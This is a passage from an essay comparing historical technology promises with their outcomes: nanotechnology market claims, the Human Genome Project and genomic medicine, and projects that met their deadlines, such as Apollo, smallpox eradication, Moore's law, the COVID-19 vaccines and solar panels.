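The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, also forecast nanotechnology's economic effects. Mihail Roco, its senior adviser on nanotechnology, used information from industry to predict in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2001) that the technology would affect about $1 trillion of products a year in 10 to 15 years. He divided that figure by $500,000 of output per worker to forecast two million jobs. When the consulting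 firm Cientifica repeated the forecast some years later, it gave the number of jobs as 200 million.

In 2014 the NSF announced that the world had reached the target two years early. Its statement, reprinted in Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, cited a survey that the NSF had partly funded, by the analyst firm Lux Research. Lux put worldwide revenue from "nano-enabled products" at $339 billion in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013.

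Lux counted the full price of any product with a nanotechnology component. According to Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, it included the value of every Chevrolet Impala because one part contained nanoparticles. Cientifica used a similar method. In its example, 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial in a $100 dose of a drug counts as $100. Cientifica forecast $1.5 trillion for 2015 without semiconductors and $2.95 trillion with them.

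Suppose a carmaker sells 200,000 cars a year at $25,000 each, and every car has a strip of trim containing $2 worth of nanoscale clay. By Lux's method, this is a $5 billion nanotechnology market, though the clay costs only $400,000. If the company puts the same trim on a second model with the same sales, the market doubles without anyone buying an extra car. Two hundred such models would be a $1 trillion market, though they would contain only $80 million worth of clay.

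This probably explains much of how revenue could triple in three years. Sales of cars, clothes and electronics grew much more slowly, so most of the increase must have come from existing kinds of product that began to include a nanoscale ingredient.

Other ways of counting give much smaller totals. In 2006 Lux found that products with nanotechnology cost 11 per cent more on average than comparable ones without it (*Nano World*, 2006). According to Nanowerk, raw nanomaterials make up less than 0.5 per cent of Lux's market forecast. The table applies both figures to a market of $1 trillion.

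| What counts as the market | Value |
|---|---|
| Full price of the products | $1,000 billion |
| Extra amount that buyers pay | About $100 billion |
| Nanomaterials alone | Less than $5 billion |

The extra price is the best rough guide to what nanotechnology added, though it was measured in 2006 and may not have lasted. Market researchers' estimates still differ widely. A report described in IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* forecast sales of $26 billion for 2015, and Shaastra's *Why nanotechnology is BIG* quotes another firm's estimate of $130 billion for 2024.

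Roco had written in 2001 of products "affected by nanotechnology", so the NSF did not change its definition afterwards, and the forecast came true on that definition. But the forecast was weak from the start. As Tim Harper points out in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, "A scale of measurement is not a market segment", and a cheap ingredient in enough expensive products was bound to satisfy the forecast.

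### Vaccines, screens, chips and cancer drugs

The most valuable nanotechnology so far is probably the lipid nanoparticle, a ball of fatty molecules about 100 nanometres across. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines use it to deliver messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein. Both vaccines arrived within a year of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Bare messenger RNA breaks down quickly and cannot easily enter cells. A cell takes in the whole particle and encloses it in an acidic compartment, where some of the fatty molecules become positively charged and help break through the compartment's wall to release the RNA. Much of the earlier development took place in Vancouver, outside the American programme, and regulators approved the first drug to use these particles in 2018.

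Quantum dots are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size. Researchers discovered them in the early 1980s, and television makers have used them since 2013 to produce purer colours. Nanoscale coatings help fabrics resist stains and reduce glare from lenses. Chip features shrank below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, but manufacturers had been shrinking them since the 1960s and would almost certainly have passed that mark without a national initiative.

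Nanoparticle cancer drugs have brought smaller gains than their developers hoped. Doxil, approved in 1995, wraps the drug doxorubicin in a fatty shell. In a trial of about 500 women whose breast cancer had spread, it held back the disease for about as long as ordinary doxorubicin but damaged the heart much less often. Adding Abraxane, which binds a drug to particles of protein, raised median survival in advanced pancreatic cancer from 6.7 months to 8.5. In 2016, University of Toronto researchers pooled ten years of animal experiments and found that a median of only 0.7 per cent of injected nanoparticles reached the tumour. The liver and spleen remove many of the rest.

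### Spending and independent reviews

American agencies' nanotechnology funding since 2001 totals nearly $47 billion, including the $1.45 billion requested for 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The 2026 request is nearly a third less than the estimate for 2025. The total is the sum of funding for research that each agency classes as nanotechnology, so it also depends on labels, though far less than the market figures do.

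In its *Fifth Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2014), the presidential advisory council PCAST urged the agencies to work harder at turning research into commercial products. The National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025) reported significant economic benefits but described the country as still in the early stages of reaping returns. It put the revenue of nanotechnology companies at nearly $1 trillion from 2002 to 2022, less than Lux had counted worldwide for 2013 alone.

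The National Academies also recommended renaming the programme the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure and concentrating on shared laboratories and instruments. That seems sensible, since researchers in many fields need such equipment, but it is a much more modest goal than the "next industrial revolution" in the White House's original announcement.

### Atomically precise manufacturing in 2026

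Kurzweil's prediction has three years left, and there is still no working assembler or desktop nanofactory. The government's April 2026 budget supplement gives 28 examples of small-business nanotechnology projects funded in 2023. They include anti-fog coatings for space helmets, filters containing silver and sensors for salmonella, but none is a machine that builds products by positioning molecules. The Texas company Zyvex Labs sells an instrument that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with a microscope tip, so that other atoms attach only at the exposed spots. Researchers use this technique to make experimental electronic devices in very small numbers.

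Chemists can also make precise structures in bulk by letting molecules arrange themselves. The 2025 Nobel prize in chemistry went to the developers of metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals of metal ions joined by organic molecules. Chemists have made more than 100,000 kinds, and companies sell a few for capturing carbon dioxide or collecting water from air. Protein design has also advanced, and David Baker shared the 2024 chemistry prize for designing proteins unlike any in nature. Drexler opened the first chapter of *Engines of Creation* with another scientist's remark that protein engineering was "the first major step" towards a general ability to engineer molecules. Drexler planned to use engineered molecules such as proteins to build a first generation of positioning machines, which would then build better ones, but nobody has yet got that far.

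## The Human Genome Project, 1986 to 2026, fast sequencing and slow cures

In June 2000, five months after announcing his nanotechnology programme, President Clinton celebrated a first draft of the human genome, the complete set of a person's DNA. DNA stores information as a string of chemical units called bases, and sequencing means reading them in order. A human genome has about three billion bases. The Human Genome Project, a public effort led by the United States and Britain, finished sequencing them early. The cost of sequencing a genome then fell faster than almost any other price on record, but the cures Clinton spoke of have come much more slowly.

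### The promises from Dulbecco to Clinton

In March 1986, the virologist and Nobel prize winner Renato Dulbecco made an early scientific case for the project in *A Turning Point in Cancer Research*. He argued that biologists could either hunt for cancer genes one by one or sequence the whole genome, and that sequencing would be far more useful. He thought the results might point to a cure for cancer in general if all tumours became malignant through similar changes, but those changes turned out to vary greatly, even between patients with the same kind of cancer. He also estimated that the project would take perhaps five years if sequencing became 50 times faster and enough people worked on it.

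Many biologists opposed the idea. According to Time's *The Gene Hunt*, David Baltimore of MIT feared that it would take money and talent from smaller projects, as the Shuttle had done in the space programme. He later changed his mind. The planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion, and work began in October 1990.

Francis Collins, who led the American effort from 1993, told the Massachusetts Medical Society what benefits he expected. In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) imagined John, a 23-year-old smoker who sees his doctor in 2010 about high cholesterol. Fifteen genetic tests put John's lifetime risk at 70 per cent for coronary artery disease, 40 per cent for lung cancer and 23 per cent for colon cancer. His doctor prescribes a cholesterol drug suited to his genes and plans yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45. John is alarmed enough to give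 up smoking. Collins was more careful about cures, and wrote that new drugs and gene therapies would generally need "many more years of intensive research".

Clinton was less careful in *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome* (2000), where he said that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Doctors would increasingly cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots", though he set no deadline. As evidence he mentioned important new drugs for some leukaemias and breast cancers. Imatinib, approved in 2001, gave most people with one form of leukaemia a nearly normal lifespan. But that leukaemia was an unusually easy target because it depends on a single abnormal gene. Researchers had identified the gene in the 1980s, so the project contributed little to the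 drug.

### Collins's dated predictions

Collins made several dated predictions. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010), he reprinted six he had made for 2010 and judged that all had come true "with some caveats". *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, gave several more for 2020. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*, Collins also told a forum in Lyons that people would live to 90 on average by 2030.

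| Due | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | Met, mainly for rare mutations with strong effects |
| 2010 | Ways to reduce the risk for several of them | Met, for example by extra screening or preventive surgery |
| 2010 | Many primary-care providers start to practise genetic medicine | Doubtful |
| 2010 | Genetic testing of embryos widely available and fiercely debated | Met in rich countries |
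| 2010 | US ban on genetic discrimination | Met in 2008 for health insurance and jobs, but not for life insurance |
| 2010 | Unequal access to genetic medicine | Met |
| 2020 | Tests of drug response standard for many drugs | Partly met, mostly for cancer drugs |
| 2020 | Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | Mostly missed |
| 2020 | Molecular profile of every tumour, with treatment to match | Missed, though common for some advanced cancers |
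| 2030 | Average lifespan of 90 | Far off, at about 79 in the United States and 84 in Japan in 2024 |

The predictions for 2010 did well, but they were undemanding. One concerned a law, another a social problem, and none depended on people's health improving. Collins also judged his prediction about primary care generously, since he acknowledged in the same article that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". The predictions for 2020, which had more to do with treatment, did worse.

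*Fast Forward to 2020* (2000) greatly underestimated how much genome data scientists would have by 2020 and greatly overestimated medical progress. It appeared in Human Genome News, a newsletter from the US Department of Energy, which paid for part of the project. The article predicted that scientists would have perhaps 1,000 complete genomes by 2020, counting all species, and they had many times that number. It also predicted at least six times as many drugs as the roughly 500 in use in 2000, or 2,500 new ones, but American regulators approved only about 640 between 2001 and 2020. Gene therapy was supposed to be routine by then, with several hundred diseases curable, but those regulators had approved gene therapies for only two inherited diseases.

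### How fast the price of a genome fell

The project's leaders declared the sequence finished in April 2003. Their original target was 2005, but in 1998 they moved it to 2003. They spent slightly less than the planned $3 billion, after adjusting for inflation. The finished sequence covered only what the machines of the time could read. About 8 per cent of the genome, most of it highly repetitive, remained unread until another group completed the sequence in 2022.

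Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). By May 2022 the cost was $525, as DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* reports. The period is about 20.7 years, so the average yearly change was:

(525 / 95,000,000)^(1/20.7) − 1 = −0.44

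The cost of sequencing therefore fell 44 per cent a year, halving about every 14 months. Sequencing became about 180,000 times cheaper over the period, compared with about 1,300 times if its price had halved every two years.

Much of this came from a change of method. The cost dropped from about $3 million to $750,000 within 2008, when the institute's laboratories replaced their machines. The old machines read fragments of 500 to 600 bases, and NHGRI assumes they had to cover the genome six times to get a reliable result. The new ones read huge numbers of fragments at once, each only 75 to 150 bases long. Short fragments are harder to place, so the new machines have to cover the genome about 30 times, but each base costs so little that the total is still far lower. The new method also uses the project's sequence as a guide for fitting the fragments together, so some of the saving since 2008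 is a return on the original $3 billion.

The cost of sequencing a genome has since fallen more slowly. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencing machines, put it at around $20,000 in 2010, $1,000 in 2015 and $200 in 2025. It fell by 45 per cent a year in the first five years and 15 per cent a year in the next ten. In 2010 Collins forecast a genome for under $1,000 within three to five years, which was very nearly right.

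In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgrade to its machines that it said would make a $60 genome possible. Two months earlier Human Longevity (2026) had begun selling whole-genome sequencing to the public for $599, about ten times as much. Manufacturers' figures usually cover little more than the supplies a machine uses, while a customer also pays for sample collection, staff, interpretation and the seller's profit. NHGRI's figures also leave out the work of identifying a person's variants and explaining what they mean. Interpretation has become cheaper too, but the price of a doctor's time has not fallen as quickly as the price of sequencing.

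### Why genomes predict so little about common diseases

Collins and his colleagues expected researchers to begin finding genes for some common illnesses within five to seven years, and researchers did so from about 2005, using genome-wide association studies. In these studies, researchers compare the DNA of many people with a disease and many without it, at hundreds of thousands of places or more, and look for variants that are more common among the patients.

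These studies found far more variants than expected. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian wrote that five to ten genes, and perhaps more, were probably involved in diabetes. A study of 2.5 million people published in *Nature* in 2024 found 1,289 separate signals for type 2 diabetes, in 611 regions of the genome. Most of the variants behind these signals change a person's risk only slightly.

Combining many small genetic effects does not give most people a useful forecast. Suppose 100 variants affect a disease, each person has an even chance of carrying each one, and each raises the risk by 10 per cent. Most people carry about 50. Someone with 60 has 1.1^10, or 2.6, times the typical risk, and only about 3 per cent of people carry that many or more. If the typical lifetime risk is 10 per cent, that person's is 26 per cent, so a doctor would be warning someone who will probably never get the disease.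 Most people who do get it would have had unremarkable results.

In John's imaginary test results, variants in a single gene, *NAT2*, multiplied his risk of lung cancer by six. The best-known common variant for lung cancer in later studies raises the risk by about 30 per cent, partly because carriers smoke more. A smoker also doesn't need a genetic test to know that he should stop. A 2016 *BMJ* review of 18 studies found that telling people their genetic risks had little or no effect on smoking, diet or exercise, so the "teachable moment" that Collins imagined seems to be rare.

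The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US public health agency, called the story of John optimistic in an early response to the lecture. It saw little investment in the kind of studies needed to make the story real.

Sequencing has been much more useful for people with rare diseases, where one mutation often has a large effect. In a British pilot study of 4,660 people, whole-genome sequencing found the cause in about a quarter of the families tested, some of whom had been looking for an answer for years. But only a quarter of those diagnoses immediately changed the patient's care, and in the other cases doctors could name the faulty gene but had nothing new to offer.

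### Cystic fibrosis, from the gene to the drugs

Cystic fibrosis was a far easier problem than diabetes because mutations in a single gene cause it. That gene carries the instructions for a channel that lets chloride out of cells. Without a working channel, thick mucus clogs the lungs and causes repeated infections. Collins's laboratory and others found the gene in 1989 after years of work, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Collins wrote that by 2010 a good graduate student could find such a gene in a few days.

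The obvious next step was to put a healthy copy of the gene into patients' lungs. Doctors began trying this in 1993, but the lungs are good at keeping out viruses, including the ones that carried the gene, and any benefit soon faded. No gene therapy for cystic fibrosis has reached the market. In his 1999 lecture, Collins mentioned another possible treatment, sodium phenylbutyrate, which was already in trials, but it did not become a treatment for cystic fibrosis either.

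The approach that worked was slower and less direct. In the late 1990s the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, began paying a small company that Vertex Pharmaceuticals later bought. The company's scientists tested a huge collection of chemicals on cells with faulty channels, and chemists then spent years improving the few that helped. American regulators approved the first resulting drug, ivacaftor, in January 2012. It holds the channel open in patients whose channels reach the cell surface but stay shut. It was first approved for a mutation that only about 4 per cent of people with cystic fibrosis have.

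The most common mutation instead makes the protein fold into the wrong shape, and the cell destroys most of it before it reaches the surface. These patients need drugs that help the protein fold as well as one that opens the channel. A combination of three drugs, sold as Trikafta, won approval in October 2019 for about 90 per cent of patients. In its main trial, it raised lung function by about 14 percentage points compared with a placebo.

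The first drug came 23 years after the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene, and Trikafta, which treats most patients, came after 30. Suppose the search for the gene had taken seven years. If modern sequencing had eliminated that search, reaching Trikafta would have taken 30 years instead of 37, a saving of less than a fifth, because the chemistry and the trials would have taken just as long.

The results for patients have been excellent. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation reports a median predicted survival of 65 years for 2020 to 2024, up from 46 in the previous five years and 34 in 2000 to 2004. Half of the babies born with the disease in the latest period should therefore live to at least 65 if death rates at each age stay as they are. This is a projection, and nobody has taken these drugs for even twenty years, but the improvement is too large and sudden for older treatments to explain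 much of it. Orenti (2026) found that the number of adults with the disease in 20 European countries rose by 45 per cent between 2014 and 2024. Among those without a transplant, average lung function rose from 66 to 79 per cent of the normal level.

In 2023 about 8 per cent of Americans with cystic fibrosis had mutations that none of these drugs could treat, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation thought their median survival might be more than a decade shorter. Many other patients can't get the drugs because of the price, which for Trikafta was listed at about $311,000 a year when it came out. In 2022 Jonathan Guo and colleagues estimated that only 12 per cent of the world's roughly 160,000 people with the disease were taking Trikafta, partly because many had never been diagnosed. Vertex (2026) reported revenue of $2.99 billion for the first three months of the year, most of it from cystic fibrosis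 drugs.

### The falling productivity of drug research

Cystic fibrosis was one of the successes, but drug research as a whole became less efficient. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, showed that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold in total. The paper called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the rule about steady improvement in computer chips. The decline continued while sequencing, chemical synthesis and the testing of compounds all became far faster.

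Scannell and colleagues suggested four main causes. A new drug has to be better than the old ones, many of which are good and now cheap. Regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules afterwards. Companies had got used to adding staff and money whenever they wanted more results. Finally, the industry had put too much faith in finding a protein that seemed relevant to a disease and testing vast numbers of chemicals against it. If the protein matters little in patients, doing this faster only produces more drugs that fail in trials.

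The last cause bears most on the genome project and is the hardest to prove. Mass testing of chemicals did produce ivacaftor, but researchers already knew that the protein it targets caused the disease. That is rarely the case for depression or Alzheimer's.

The decline has since stopped. In 2020 Scannell and other colleagues reported that productivity had levelled off around 2010 and then improved a little. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Better knowledge of which proteins matter is probably part of the reason, but companies have also turned to rare diseases, where trials can be small and prices high. More than half of the drugs approved in 2024 were for rare diseases, so the number of patients who benefit has grown more slowly than the number of drugs.

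### The sceptics and the evidence from drug trials

The physiologist Michael Joyner and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth have been among the most persistent critics of genomic medicine. Twenty years after Collins's lecture, they wrote in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (2019) that the health benefits he described "haven't come to pass" and asked for fewer promises and more debate.

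Collins had already answered similar complaints. He told Big Think that nobody who understood how discoveries reach patients could have expected medicine to change within a year or two, and that he hoped he had never said so. That is fair, but his lecture had allowed eleven years. In *A genome story*, another anniversary article, Collins expected a growing list of benefits over "one or two decades—or however long it takes", a forecast that can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

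Joyner and Paneth are right about John. Predicting people's risk of common diseases was central to the 1999 lecture, and it has changed the care of very few people. Their case is weaker on drugs, where genetics has helped in a way that most patients never see. Eric Minikel and colleagues compared thousands of drug programmes in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) and found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval when human genetics linked its target to the disease.

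Even an advantage of that size had a small overall effect, because only about 7 per cent of the programmes had genetic support. If 9 per cent of unsupported drugs succeed, then about 23 per cent of supported ones do, and genetics would have raised the industry's overall success rate from 9 per cent to 10. If half of all programmes had genetic support and the advantage held, the rate would be about 16 per cent. The advantage might not hold, because the strongest results were for diseases caused by a single gene, and only a limited number of those have enough patients to attract a company.

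### Gene editing since 2023

Casgevy, the first treatment to use the gene-editing technique CRISPR, won British approval in November 2023 and American approval a month later. It treats sickle cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin bends red blood cells out of shape and causes attacks of severe pain. Scientists had known the exact fault in the protein since the 1950s, so this was another case where a cure came long after the cause was known.

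Casgevy leaves that fault in place and restarts production of fetal haemoglobin, the form people make before birth. A gene called *BCL11A* normally helps to switch this form off later in development. Technicians take stem cells from the patient's blood, use CRISPR to disable the part of *BCL11A* that works in red blood cells, and return the cells after chemotherapy has cleared space in the bone marrow. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe attack.

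Genome-wide studies had pointed to *BCL11A* in 2007 and 2008. Such studies are poor at predicting one person's health, but these gave drug developers a target. A treatment followed in about 15 years, which was quick compared with cystic fibrosis.

Few people have received Casgevy. Its American list price is $2.2 million, and patients need months of preparation and weeks in hospital. Only about 40 had been treated commercially by the autumn of 2025, though sickle cell disease affects roughly 100,000 Americans and millions of Africans. Vertex, which sells Casgevy, said that it and a new painkiller together accounted for more than a quarter of the company's revenue growth in early 2026. A quarter of that growth is about $55 million, which at list price would represent only about 25 more Casgevy patients than in the same months of 2025, even if none of it came from the painkiller.

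In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. He had inherited a severe liver disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half of the babies who have it. In about six months, a team led by Kiran Musunuru and Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas designed, made and tested an editor that changes the single wrong letter in his gene. They delivered it in lipid nanoparticles, the kind of carrier used in the COVID-19 vaccines. After three doses, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medicine, and he went home that June.

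Six months from diagnosis to treatment is very fast, and would not have been possible without cheap sequencing. But this was one patient, and his doctors did not biopsy his liver to see how many cells they had changed. The liver is also the easiest organ to reach with these particles, and most other inherited diseases affect organs that are much harder to reach. The team estimated that the treatment cost about as much as a liver transplant, around $800,000, with several companies working free or at a discount. Another child with a different mutation would need a different editor. In November 2025 the heads of the US drug regulator proposed approving such treatments on evidence from a few patients at a time, because many of these mutations are too rare for an ordinary trial.

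## Promises kept on time or early, 1961 to 2021

The Human Genome Project finished its sequence two years before its original deadline. Other large projects since 1945 have also met their targets or come very close, and a fair sample has to include them.

### Apollo

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out", in a speech that NASA reprints as *Excerpt from the 'Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs'*. At the time, the United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 and its crew returned to Earth four days later, five months before the decade ended.

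NASA had been studying lunar landings since 1959, and the physics was well understood. NASA still needed a big enough rocket and a great deal of engineering, and it got the money for both early. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, so engineers could work on the hardest problems first. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964.

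Kennedy asked for $531 million for the first year and estimated another $7 billion to $9 billion over the following five. Apollo had cost $25.8 billion by 1973, but Kennedy's figures covered only the early years. By most accounts NASA's administrator, James Webb, gave the White House an estimate of about $20 billion, roughly double what his engineers had told him. Apollo exceeded that estimate by 29 per cent, a modest overrun for an aerospace project.

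Apollo's goal was also easier to meet than the Shuttle's. Kennedy promised only one trip to the Moon, so NASA didn't need customers or a low price. NASA landed six crews, at more than $4 billion per landing, before it stopped going.

NASA's attempt to return to the Moon has gone more slowly. In 2019 Vice-President Pence set 2024 as the date for the Artemis programme's first landing. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, gave a projected date of 2028. Artemis has received about $6 billion a year, while Apollo's budget peaked at roughly $42 billion in today's money. Apollo had already shown that a landing was possible, so the delay is good evidence that money and organisation helped a lot in keeping Apollo on time.

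### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) first decided to eradicate smallpox in 1959, but its members provided no special funds and it assigned at most six medical officers to the work. In 1966 there were still 10 to 15 million cases a year. That year the members voted by a very narrow margin to provide $2.4 million for the first year of a new programme. They proposed to eradicate the disease within ten years of 1 January 1967.

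The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977. *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, puts the time taken at 10 years, 9 months and 26 days, so the programme missed its ten-year deadline by almost ten months. International spending was $98 million, about twice the estimate. Including the affected countries' own spending, the total was about $300 million, less than a quarter of what the disease had cost the world in 1967 alone.

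Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. It infected only humans, nobody carried it for long, and the rash made cases easy to find. One dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat gave long protection. Teams in west and central Africa discovered that the disease spread more slowly than most people had thought, so they could stop an outbreak by finding it early and containing it at once. Even so, *Lessons and Benefits* reports that the gap between success and failure was narrow in several countries, and that luck in local politics often decided the result.

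WHO's other eradication campaigns show how much the choice of disease mattered. It started a malaria eradication programme in 1955 and abandoned the goal in 1969. In 1988 it set out to eradicate polio by 2000, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The oral polio vaccine needs refrigeration and several doses. Fewer than one infected person in a hundred is paralysed, so the virus can spread a long way before anyone notices it.

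### Moore's forecast for 1975

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild, forecast that the chip with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000 components by 1975 (Moore 1965, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*). The number was then about 50 and had been doubling every year, and Moore expected the doubling to continue for ten years. He extrapolated from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

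Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reported that the doubling had held. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) he split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely. Together these explain a factor of 640, and the remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, mostly wasting less of the surface. Moore thought designers could gain at most another factor of four that way, so he predicted that doubling would soon take two years instead of one. That forecast held up well for decades.

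Moore judged his own prediction generously. His 1965 article was about the chips with the lowest cost per component, while his 1975 graph plotted the most complex chips, and its last point was a type of memory chip that was unusually easy to pack tightly. Intel's main processor at the time had only about 5,000 transistors. The number of components did double every year for the most complex chips, but not for every kind.

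Moore had written that the target required no fundamental research and that "only the engineering effort is needed". Each improvement also made chips cheaper, which brought in buyers whose purchases paid for the next improvement. Later the forecast became partly self-fulfilling, because manufacturers used it as a schedule and expected their rivals to do the same.

### COVID-19 vaccines

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. *Disease X ver1.0*, written by vaccine developers that spring, put the usual time from idea to licence at 10 to 20 years and the fastest so far at five. Americans received their first shots outside trials on 14 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

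The promised number of vaccine doses arrived late. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reported that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, about a fifth of the goal. The government had distributed 300 million by the start of May.

Much of the scientific work was already done. Researchers studying the related disease MERS had learned to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Others had spent decades working on messenger RNA and the fatty particles that carry it. Moderna and government scientists could therefore settle their design two days after receiving the sequence, and the first volunteer received an injection 63 days after that, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

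Developers then overlapped steps that they normally take one at a time. Every company that reached the final stage of trials by January 2021 started that stage before finishing the first. Some ran animal studies alongside human ones, or relied on earlier studies of vaccines built the same way. One company reviewed its mid-stage results in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Manufacturers also made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, often with the government bearing the risk. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion.

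Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners* estimated the time saved by comparing the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine with earlier products.

| Step | Earlier product | COVID-19 vaccine | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting volunteers | 813 days (rabies vaccine) | About 112 days | About 700 |
| Waiting for enough infections to compare groups | 529 days (HPV vaccine) | 105 days | 424 |
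| Regulator's review | About 304 days (typical drug) | 21 days | 283 |

The delays total about 1,400 days. With the eleven months that the work took, the schedule would have been nearly five years, four-fifths of it waiting. The same delays would take up almost 40 per cent of a ten-year schedule, and much of the rest would be the kind of laboratory research that scientists had finished before 2020.

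These comparisons are loose. The rabies trial was a small, early one with 101 volunteers and no emergency to attract them. The wait for infections was also short, because the virus was spreading so fast. No amount of money would have produced the same result in 105 days for a rare disease. Regulators also accepted less evidence at first, authorising the vaccines after volunteers had been followed for a median of two months, while a full licence normally requires at least six.

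*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) describes four ways to speed up medical research: more money, parallel work, taking risks before results are in, and better procedures. COVID-19 vaccine developers used all four. Most diseases don't justify that expense, because companies abandon about 90 per cent of vaccine candidates and would waste most of the money if they built a factory for each one.

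The vaccines' benefit was large but hard to measure. Exemplars in Global Health's *What the world learned from the speedy development of the COVID vaccine* cites an estimate of 19.8 million deaths prevented in the first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that vaccination had saved about 2.5 million lives by late 2024. Both figures depend on models of how many people would have died without vaccination.

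CEPI (2022), a coalition that funds vaccine research, has since proposed having a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of the next threat. Pfizer's trial took 105 days just to record enough infections, so CEPI's target would require regulators to allow initial use based on other evidence.

### Solar panels

Promises about solar power failed before they succeeded. In 1975 the US government began a project to cut the price of solar panels to 50 cents per watt of capacity by 1985 and have American factories producing 500 megawatts of panels a year by then. In 1985 panels still cost several times the target, and world production was little more than 20 megawatts. The price, adjusted for inflation, reached the target around 2010. In 2011 the Department of Energy set a new target of 6 cents a kilowatt-hour by 2020 for electricity from large solar farms, and in 2017 it announced that the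 industry had met the target three years early.

Solar panels had been improving steadily. Max Roser of Our World in Data (2020) calculated that their price fell from $106 a watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, in 2019 dollars, dropping about 20 per cent with each doubling of total installed capacity. By late 2024 wholesale buyers were paying around 10 cents a watt. The 1975 planners were wrong mostly about how soon production would grow. It grew quickly only after Japan and Germany began paying people to install panels and China then built enormous factories.

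Official forecasters later made the opposite mistake by underestimating the growth of solar power. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 597 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024, and solar produced about 7 per cent of the world's electricity that year.

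Cost forecasts did no better. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way, Doyne Farmer and colleagues examined 2,905 projections. The average projected fall in solar costs between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6 per cent a year, and no projection exceeded 6 per cent. Costs actually fell 15 per cent a year. Extending the earlier trend would have been much more accurate.

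Reactor costs moved in the opposite direction, and *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) offers a reason. The paper classifies technologies by how complicated their design is and how much builders have to adapt them to each site. A solar panel is simple and the same everywhere, while a nuclear station is complicated and has to suit its site, its owner and local rules. Matching the peak capacity of one large reactor would take 2.5 million 400-watt panels. A panel factory can therefore try a small change, measure the result within days and apply it to the next million panels, while a reactor builder might wait ten years to learn whether a change had helped.

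Farmer, James McNerney and colleagues modelled the effect of complexity in 2011. In their model, changing one component also changes the cost of the components connected to it, and engineers keep the change only if the combined cost falls. The more connections there are, the harder it is to find a change worth keeping. In the simplest version, the exponent b in the learning formula is 1/d, where d is the number of components that each change affects. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is then 21 per cent if d is 3 and 7 per cent if d is 10. The model explains slow learning but not the negative rates seen in American reactors, because its engineers never have to accept a change that raises costs, as real engineers do when safety rules change.

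Even solar power depends partly on work done outside the factory. American households pay far more than Australian ones for a rooftop system using similar panels, mainly because of sales costs, permits and labour.

### Experts who said it could not happen soon

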